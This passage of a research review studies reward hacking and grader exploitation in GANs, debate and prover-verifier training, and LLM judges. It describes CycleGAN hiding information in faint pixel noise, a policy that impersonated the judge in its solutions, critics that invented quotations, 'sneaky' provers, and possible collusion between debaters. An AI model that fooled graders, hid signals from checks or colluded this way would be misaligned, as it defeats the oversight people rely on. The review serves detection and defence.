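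This can also happen by accident if the discriminator uses ImageNet features. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) built their discriminators on a frozen ImageNet classifier. They avoided Inception-V3 because FID also uses it. On faces, their Projected GAN with a FastGAN generator achieved an FID of 3.08, compared with 7.32 for a version of StyleGAN2. But when 28 people compared sheets of images, they tended to find Projected GAN's faces less realistic and less varied than StyleGAN2's. On most of the other datasets, people's judgments broadly agreed with FID.

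Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated the comparison on faces, using versions of FastGAN and StyleGAN2 with similar FIDs and variety. The FastGAN faces were visibly more distorted, and the distance based on CLIP features correctly ranked StyleGAN2 as better. They conclude that information about ImageNet classes had passed from the discriminator to the generator, which reproduced details that improve FID.

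CLIP is not a complete solution, though. In the original comparison, Sauer and colleagues also calculated distances with SwAV, CLIP and VirTex to rule out this kind of overlap. All three measures favoured Projected GAN, contrary to the human judges' verdict. The two groups used different versions of CLIP and trained their generators differently, so their results do not conflict directly.

A discriminator with pretrained features does not always make FID unreliable. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) reports that such discriminators improved FID and that people preferred the resulting images to those from the StyleGAN2 baseline. People chose the new images 53.8 per cent of the time for faces, 60.5 per cent for churches and 63.5 per cent for cats.

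*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of automatic measures with human judgement. More than 1,000 people gave 207,000 verdicts on whether images from 41 models were real or generated. No existing automatic measure agreed strongly with these verdicts. People found images from diffusion models the most realistic on most of the image collections, while FID often ranked GANs higher. Replacing Inception-V3 with a newer network, DINOv2, removed the discrepancy and worked better than replacing it with SwAV or CLIP. Human verdicts were needed to find out which automatic measure to trust. The verdicts covered only realism, and Stein and colleagues found no measure that could reliably identify memorised images.

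Researchers still use FID for diffusion models, which have no discriminator. Razafindralambo and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several diffusion models improved the training objective but did not consistently improve FID. A training score and an outside measure can therefore diverge even when the generator has no second model to adapt to.

### CycleGAN's hidden signal

In an ordinary GAN, the two networks have opposite goals. CycleGAN, which translates one kind of image into another, also contains two networks that share a goal. One turns aerial photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into aerial photographs. Discriminators check that the results look realistic. Both translators also train to reduce the difference between an original photograph and the version that has been turned into a map and back. The second translator therefore partly grades the first, since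 its reconstruction determines part of the first one's score.

The developers hoped that this would produce accurate maps. But a map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of a roof, so an ordinary map does not contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructions were too good. In one example, the map showed a white roof with black dots as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

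The first network had encoded the missing details in the map as faint variations between neighbouring pixels, and the second had learned to decode them. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise to the map before passing it to the second network. Noise of about 3 levels on the 256-level brightness scale, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, so the information was in the fine detail and not in the visible map.

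Changes in both networks made this possible. Chu and colleagues could make the second network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map, and the signal needed became weaker as training went on. They describe the second network as "cooperating" by becoming easier to manipulate. This resembles the verifier in Anil and colleagues' toy experiment, which accepted false messages after training with a prover that shared its goal. Neither the realism check nor the reconstruction score revealed the problem, because the maps looked right and the reconstructions were excellent.

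Later work adapted the test to prevent the hidden signal. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) adds weak noise during training so that a faint signal can no longer reliably carry information. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) filters out the fine detail that carries the signal. Its system generates microscope images of cell nuclei to train a separate program that finds nuclei. That program performed better on two public datasets after the filtering, which is independent evidence that the hidden signal had made the images less useful.

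### What carries over to language models

A developer could easily adapt the auxiliary discriminator by training a second grader on the same labels as the first, from a different random start, and never using its scores for training. If the two graders start to disagree about the policy's latest outputs, the policy has probably adapted to the first one. Agreement would be much less informative, because both graders would learn any errors in the labels, just as ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 shared a bias toward ImageNet classes.

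Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a test similar to the noise test when they added apologies to answers, since an apology should not change a judge's verdict on safety. But their approach works only for features that someone has thought to change, whereas random noise disturbed CycleGAN's signal before anyone knew what form the signal took.

The theorem about variety is harder to apply. With a billion parameters and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about two trillion outputs, too many to matter in practice. Low variety also differs from a false accept. Each of DCGAN's 160,000 faces might deserve to pass, and a language model that always gives the same correct answer to a sum is working correctly. Counting near-duplicates would be more useful for open-ended requests, or for spotting stock phrases like those Rentschler and Roberts saw when their model's accuracy collapsed.

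The danger could be larger or smaller for language models than for GANs. A GAN's generator receives more detailed feedback, because training calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's score. This makes faint, unnatural exploits easy to find. A language model usually receives only a score for the whole answer, so it has to find an exploit by chance. But the discriminator has a true label for every image, which many graders of language models lack.

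## Evidence from debate and prover-verifier training

Debate training adds an opponent to make up for missing labels. A generator model answers a question, and a critic model argues against the answer before the grader, called the judge, gives its verdict. The critic gains whatever reward the generator loses.

### Why an opponent should expose shared errors

The grader in the earlier example mistakes warnings for safety. If it passes 90 per cent of safe answers and 95 per cent of harmful answers that carry a warning, training favours the harmful ones. A critic that stays silent about a harmful answer earns 0.05 on average. If the critic points out that full instructions follow the warning, and the judge then passes only 30 per cent of such answers, the critic earns 0.70. The generator now does better by writing safe answers, provided that more than 30 per cent of them still pass after criticism.

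In debate, the critic also earns reward when it persuades the judge to reject a good answer. Debate therefore depends on the critic noticing real faults and on the judge finding true objections more convincing than false ones. Unlike the attackers used in safety training, a critic can at least argue against a mistake the grader would otherwise make.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models through debate on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations, but can assess each one when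 a debater raises it.

"AI Safety via Debate" first reports an experiment with small images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels from an image named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. A search program chose the pixels and the rules fixed who would lie, so the experiment tested the debate game but not the training of the players.

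Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. The rules let players reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so an honest player could not expose a false claim of an 8 by pointing to an empty space where an 8 would have had ink.

Later theoretical work aims to strengthen the incentive for honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that honest answers be the best strategy at equilibrium and that models with realistic computing power be able to reach that equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that an earlier design guaranteed only that a winning reply to each dishonest strategy exists, and the critic must still find it. The paper's own design makes honesty the best choice on every question, whatever the opponent does. The proof covers only the rules of the game, so only experiments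 can establish what a neural network learns from playing it.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a large policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so a weaker model was then grading a stronger one.

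The problems resembled those of the AIME mathematics competition and had known answers. Kenton and colleagues withheld the answer key from debate training and used it only to measure the results.

The same network played the generator and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. It could reason privately in both roles, but the judge saw only the finished solution and the critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, the generator earned 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The two rewards added up to 1, apart from penalties for breaking the format or exceeding the critique's word limit of 50, 100 or 150.

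Two other versions served as comparisons. In the baseline, the judge scored the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, which gave an approximate upper limit for training with a judge.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues treated a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the sign of reward hacking. The MCC measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

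MCC = (TA × TR − FA × FR) / √((TA + FA)(TA + FR)(TR + FA)(TR + FR))

where TA and TR are the numbers of true accepts and true rejects, and FA and FR are the numbers of false accepts and false rejects. A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, 0 means that the verdicts carry no information, and −1 means that every verdict is wrong.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers to risky requests, the MCC falls from 0.79 at the early checkpoint to exactly 0 at the late one, because the late grader passes 95 per cent of safe answers and the same share of harmful ones. The grader's verdicts at the late checkpoint are still right 59 per cent of the time, so simple accuracy makes it look better than it is.

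The MCC can fall if the judge passes more bad answers or if it rejects more good ones, which makes it suitable for detecting exploitation by either player. It can also be written in terms of the policy's accuracy a, the average score S, the true-accept rate p and the false-accept rate f:

MCC = (p − f) × √(a(1 − a) / (S(1 − S)))

The sign depends only on p − f, the same difference that decides whether bad answers spread in Rad and colleagues' model of training.

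The formula also shows that the MCC can fall even when the judge is no easier to fool. If p stays at 0.9 and f at 0.2 while the policy's accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Between 65 and 75 per cent, roughly the range in this experiment, it falls by only about 0.02. A developer should still check whether accuracy is also falling before concluding that the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

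### Higher accuracy that lasted

In the baseline, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising and the MCC dropped. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | What set the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
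| True answers | Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate beat the baseline by 2.1 points, about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also ran the baseline only three times, debate four times with different word limits or prompts, and training on true answers once.

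The lasting accuracy is probably more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training the baseline at the right moment.

A developer could see signs of trouble in the transcripts without an answer key. The baseline generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, although its parameters never changed. Impersonation is the clearer sign, since the evaluations also became shorter under debate when Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge.

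### One network in two opposed roles

The judge was frozen, so the baseline's decline is reward hacking, not silent collusion. The debate runs tested whether one network could learn two opposed roles without losing the benefit of the opposition, but did not test a grader that learns alongside the policy.

Debate's constant-sum reward removes one danger of having both roles share a network. The two roles' rewards add up to the same total whoever wins, so the network gains nothing overall when one role makes the other's task easier. In the programming experiment by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, the model could get more reward as a verifier by writing obviously broken programs for itself to reject.

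The win rate can stay steady either because both players are improving at the same pace or because neither is still learning. To distinguish these cases, Kenton and colleagues matched generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training and the critic until about 25 per cent, after which neither made consistent progress. They saw no clear cycles in which one player repeatedly lost the ability to beat an earlier opponent.

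The method also assumes that both players try to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to start with models that do not collude and to keep rewarding them for opposing each other.

### Critics that exploit the judge

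The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejects everything gives the generator nothing to learn from, just like one that accepts everything.

Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will probably lead to such exploitation by default unless the rules restrict the players. Their word limits worked, but a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, critiques contained bold type, capital letters and petty objections to the wording of problems. In one prompt, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction, and late in training the critic rarely conceded.

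Even a critic with no blind spot may fail to correct the judge's. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the reward required only that. When the reward instead depended on the frozen judge reaching the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly.

Letting the generator reply to the critique helped when the judge was weak. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily persuaded. Adding the generator's reply improved both the MCC and accuracy, which nearly matched the result for the standard judge without a reply. The reply brought no advantage with the standard judge.

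### Rising accuracy with a worsening judge

Kenton and colleagues discuss another, concurrent experiment whose results appear to conflict with theirs. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct through debate on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then attacked it in the last turn.

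These results are compatible because training depends on how solutions compare. Suppose 80 per cent of solutions are correct, and the judge at first passes 90 per cent of correct solutions and 50 per cent of incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right 82 per cent of the time. If the critic's attacks reduce those pass rates to 30 and 10 per cent, the verdicts are right only 42 per cent of the time. But a correct solution is then three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so the generator continues to learn.

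Kenton and colleagues cite task difficulty as a key difference between the two experiments. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the researchers in that experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiment used harder problems and a more capable model, which still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

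The length of the critiques may matter at least as much. The critic had the last word in both experiments, but Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they removed that limit, their critic also exploited the judge, but unlike in the other experiment, accuracy fell. The two groups also emphasize different outcomes. A developer who only needs a better generator might accept a judge that rejects many good answers, but could not use that judge's verdicts to monitor the model.

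### Whether the critic has to learn

A fixed critic may not be enough to protect the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than the baseline, or did worse, and concluded that the critic has to train with the generator.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result using a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique prevented the drop in accuracy. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference.

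The main analysis covered only 28 problems in three fields, and the researchers do not rule out that stronger critics would help. Selection also only chooses among answers the model already writes, whereas training can develop a new behavior over many updates, as it did when the baseline generator learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic may therefore look adequate in a selection experiment but fail later in a long training run.

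### A planted blind spot

A natural blind spot is hard to study because nobody knows in advance where it is. In a LessWrong post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues planted one in a critic and measured whether training removed it. They first trained the critic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to defer to its opponent on health questions but judge other subjects normally. A frozen model then answered multiple-choice questions, giving deliberately wrong answers to half of them, and the critic had to agree or disagree with each answer. The researchers kept only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly.

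The critic earned a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. When it accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength c withheld the reward with probability c and otherwise gave it in full. Accepting such a lie therefore earned 1 − c on average, which is 0 with a perfect judge and 0.9 with the weakest one tested. Rejecting the lie always earned more, but only 0.1 more with the weakest judge.

Planting the blind spot reduced the share of health lies that the critic caught from 56 to 8 per cent. Training against a perfect judge slowly undid much of the damage. After 6,380 steps the critic caught about 74 per cent of the lies, and the figure was still rising. The same model without a planted blind spot had levelled off near 90 per cent much earlier. The gap between the two was larger with weaker judges.

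Lowering c makes the penalty both smaller and more random, so the experiment cannot separate these two effects of a weak judge. Real language models used as judges did slightly worse than artificial judges that caught the same share of lies. Brown and colleagues suggest that a real judge may miss the same lies every time, so the critic is never penalised for accepting them, but they did not test this.

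Only the critic learned in this experiment, and the artificial judges had access to the true answers. The experiment therefore tests whether an existing blind spot disappears under favourable conditions, and gives no evidence about how often joint training creates one. The final measurements during training each used only about 54 lies, so the rise from 58 to 74 per cent over the last three measurements comes from about nine questions.

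In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters, which shared one network, and kept the judge fixed. They began with a model trained to give wrong answers on every subject. During debate training, they prompted it to keep answering badly on health questions, which made up about 14 per cent of the questions. Accuracy recovered well on other subjects but more slowly on health, especially in longer debates.

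The debaters' weakness on health questions was better explained by a failure of improvement on other subjects to carry over to health than by collusion to protect each other's wrong answers. They agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, and the judges usually penalised their attempts to answer badly. When half of the training questions were about health, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health and other questions. When the researchers removed the instruction, the difference disappeared. A persistent weakness in one subject is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the players share an interest in hiding it.

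### Retraining the verifier in rounds

The graders in all these debates were fixed. An earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the grader. It used models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The grader, called the verifier, was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then the prover, a single network, played either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role, chosen at random. It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The convincing incorrect solutions became labelled examples for the next verifier.

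Two design features guarded against the verifier merely adapting to the prover. Each new verifier started from the same initial model and trained on a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds, so flaws in one verifier's parameters did not carry over to the next. The prover and verifier also trained on different problems, which kept the verifier from simply memorising the answers to the problems it had to score.

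The sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find mistakes that fooled the verifier. Separately trained attackers had the same difficulty, so the improvement did not depend on the two roles sharing a network. These attackers could exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fourth round of retraining. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round.

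A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The paper suggests that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poor training settings may also explain the result. The same problem could arise in any system where the policy and the grader are copies of the same model.

Even with correct labels, the verifier could also learn to score well by recognising whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role, without checking the mathematics. In the first round, the two kinds of solution soon differed so much in style that a very small network could tell them apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the small network did little better than chance, so the verifier could no longer use that shortcut.

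In one variant, which was closer to ordinary joint training, the prover had no assigned role and trained only on the verifier's score until fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were correct. The next verifier then trained on labelled solutions that the prover had produced during this training. Later provers generally took longer to fall below 20 per cent. Correct labels on a policy's latest exploits can therefore strengthen a grader trained on them, but here the labels had to come from an answer key.

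### The effect on people checking the answers

The researchers also asked whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people gave 15,983 verdicts, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only to be correct as on less optimised solutions.

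The helpful prover avoided this. People judged its solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, and by the end they did as well as they had on solutions from the untrained prover. But the helpful prover's own accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this shortfall with a separate "translator", which rewrites a fixed solver's answers so that a verifier can check them.

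The sneaky prover's mistakes apparently became harder for people to spot as well. If so, an exploit learned against a model can also deceive human reviewers in an audit. But the evidence comes from a pilot study in which only ten people judged the rounds in order over a month. They may have become tired, or better at the task, so the study cannot establish how much of the change was due to the solutions.

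## Comparing the grader with a judge kept out of training

OpenAI's researchers knew when the prover had fooled the verifier because they had an answer key. A developer without an answer key can record scores from a held-out judge, which never trains the policy or the grader, and check whether the judge's scores rise along with the grader's.

Two papers from 2022 established the design. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their human preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to measure it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled the data for smaller reward models, which were used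 to train the policies, and its scores showed when those policies stopped improving. The gold model's scores were correct by definition in that experiment, but in practice a held-out judge gives only another estimate, and two halves of one dataset contain the same labellers' mistakes.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the design under ideal conditions. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and they also recorded the ordinary score alone. In six of eight runs the model learned to earn the bonus while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The two scores began to diverge anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a comparison made only early in a run could have missed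 it. Because the scores differed only by the bonus, any bias in the ordinary judge affected both and could not make them diverge.

### Cross-scoring

Joint training complicates the comparison because both the grader and the policy change. A developer who has saved early and late versions of both can have each grader score each policy's answers to the same prompts. The scores below are invented for a run in which the logged score rises from 0.60 to 0.85.

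| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| New policy | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The rise of 0.25 has three parts:

- Grader leniency is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06, the extra score that the new grader gives to the old policy's answers.
- Policy change is 0.63 − 0.60 = 0.03, the extra score that the new policy earns from the old grader.
- Interaction is 0.25 − 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.16, the part that appears only when the new grader scores the new policy.

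By the old grader's standard the policy has hardly improved, and almost two-thirds of the rise depends on the new pairing.

The grader's part can reflect a correction rather than leniency, because a new grader may score old answers higher after it stops rejecting good ones. The policy's part can include reward hacking, because exploiting a weakness that both graders share raises the new policy's score with either of them. For example, if the old grader already accepted harmful answers that carry a warning, a policy that learned to add warnings would appear to have improved, and the interaction could be zero. Adding a column for a held-out judge helps with this. The old grader cannot be that judge because its scores trained the policy early in the run.

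### Why a large interaction is a warning but not proof

Two very different runs could produce the same scores. Suppose each score is the share of answers that pass, and take 100 answers from the new policy.

| | Both models improved | Both models share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90 | 60 |
| New grader passes | 82 good, 3 bad | 57 good, 28 bad |
| Old grader passes | 60 good, 3 bad | 54 good, 9 bad |

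In both runs, the new grader passes 85 answers and the old grader passes 63. In the first run, the old grader wrongly rejects a third of the good answers, perhaps because they are unlike those in its training data. In the second, the new grader has learned to accept the policy's mistakes.

If the new grader passes everything that the old one passes, the graders disagree about 22 answers. All 22 are good in the first run, but 19 are bad in the second. A developer with little time can therefore learn a lot by checking the answers that only the new grader accepts. Checking only those answers will miss bad answers that both graders accept.

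Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a large, favourable interaction. They trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to difficult mathematics problems. The "old" judge learned from answers by weaker, mostly older models, and the "new" judge from answers by stronger, mostly newer ones. The table covers judges built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with DPO, and gives results in percentage points relative to the old judge's accuracy on older models' answers.

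| | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0 | −5.5 |
| New judge | +0.2 | +1.5 |

The interaction is 1.5 + 5.5 − 0.2 = 6.8 points. These figures measure accuracy against an answer key, so the new judge really was better at assessing the newer answers. A developer with only the judges' scores could not have known this.

The experiment also shows that a frozen judge can become stale. In all nine combinations of model and training method, the old judge was 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer answers. The answers came from separate models rather than from one policy at different stages of training, so the loss in a real run may be larger or smaller.

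### Replaying a run's judge calls

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared a policy's judgements with those of an outside judge throughout training. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated environment of nine apps. GPT-5.4 wrote criteria for each task and scored every attempt against them, and its verdicts set the reward. The researchers saved the judging prompts and afterwards sent those from each training step to the policy as it had been one step earlier, so that only the model giving the verdict differed.

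Over the whole run, the policy agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4 per cent of 60,689 verdicts. It would have agreed on 72.0 per cent if it had passed everything. The kind of error it made changed during the run, which the overall figure does not show.

| | First quarter of training | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on which the two models agreed | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed | 31.5% | 23.8% |
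| Share of those failures that the policy passed | 22.1% | 34.9% |

The share of failures that the policy wrongly passed rose by more than half, but there were fewer failures, so these errors grew only from about 7 per cent of all verdicts to 8 per cent. A developer who monitored only overall agreement would have noticed almost no change.

The policy's own verdicts did not affect the reward, so any growth in leniency was a side effect of learning the tasks, as it was in Chen and Pan's image generator. But the criteria also changed during the run, and the later failures may have been harder to spot. The replay paired early checkpoints with early attempts and late checkpoints with late attempts. Sending the early prompts to a late checkpoint would fill one of the missing cells in the cross-scoring table and help show whether the policy became more lenient or the failures became harder to spot.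 GPT-5.4 can also be wrong, so some of the verdicts counted as the policy's errors may have been correct.

A policy can also be lenient in choosing what to check. When merging proposed criteria into a final list, the policy kept 15.3 on average, while GPT-5.4 kept 6.3. Only 31.3 per cent of the policy's criteria were failed by at least one attempt, compared with 46.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Comparing the two models' verdicts on a fixed list of criteria would not reveal this leniency.

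The grader's leniency did not prevent real progress. In a separate run, the policy graded itself, and a criterion counted as passed only if all three verdicts agreed. Its success rate on held-out AppWorld tasks, measured by programmatic checks, rose from 69.4 to 81.1 per cent. With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, it reached 85.3 per cent.

### A policy that pleased judges it had never met

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the gold-judge design to newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller models gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the gold judge's. The smaller models then served as frozen graders while three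 policies trained for up to 1,200 steps.

When the graders did not reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their grader while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger graders only delayed this decline. When the graders reasoned, scores from both the grader and the gold judge rose.

Tests of the graders before training did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a grader that used the gold judge's rubrics but did not reason scored 89.7, and the best reasoning grader scored 89.3. The gold judge's scores for policies trained with the non-reasoning grader still declined.

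The success of the reasoning graders was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read at least 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to consistently mislead the gold judge instead of doing the tasks. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times but could not stop this behaviour.

The same policy also scored well when judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a test that uses a language model as judge, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. This ranked the policy, a small and exploitative model, above several much stronger models.

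The gold judge was not strictly held out, because the grader was trained on its scores and reasoning. The grader may have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses and led the policy to exploit them. GPT-4.1 had no such role in the grader's training, so its verdicts are stronger evidence that an exploit can transfer to a held-out judge. But the transfer was uneven. The Llama policy scored only 39.1 per cent on the test's harder prompts, and policies built on two Qwen models did not match its results. A later version of the Llama policy, trained with a grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts.

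The graders were frozen, so this is reward hacking rather than collusion, but silent collusion could defeat the held-out test in the same way. If the policy finds a weakness that many judges share, their scores won't diverge. One possible sign was that the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden jump in both the grader's and the gold judge's scores is a good reason to read the answers.

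Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, the model that had learned to praise its own answers scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for a model trained without the bonus. But on a separate test of instruction following, it scored only 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the other model.

### What makes a judge independent

A fresh copy of the policy may be a poor outside judge, even if it does not know who wrote the answer it is assessing. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71.0 per cent of the wrong ones on average.

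General leniency could explain that figure, so the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six. In an analysis that resembles cross-scoring, they allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, then measured whether judges favoured their own mistakes. All six did. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepted half of other models' mistakes would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

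Hiding the original answer did not solve the problem. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first attempt, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79.0 per cent of cases. These models had not been trained together, so a model and its copy can share many errors before joint training begins. The rates are probably high because medical images are difficult for these fairly small models. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

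Choosing a different model helps less than one might expect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a simple measure of how far two models' errors overlap:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two models "agree" on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is the excess agreement (0.09) divided by the largest possible excess (0.18), which is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the probabilities the models assign to each option.

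Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. The researchers warn that a held-out judge is not enough unless the developer also accounts for its similarity to the model being judged.

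More capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. On one set of four-option questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. Accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each chose the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a standard test of judges. Yet *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The paper estimates that n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much information as

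n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, the result is only 1.4.

The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was much lower, at 0.07. A weaker judge can therefore add information, but it also adds mistakes. On the standard test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed panel of eleven. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the leading models 68.0 per cent.

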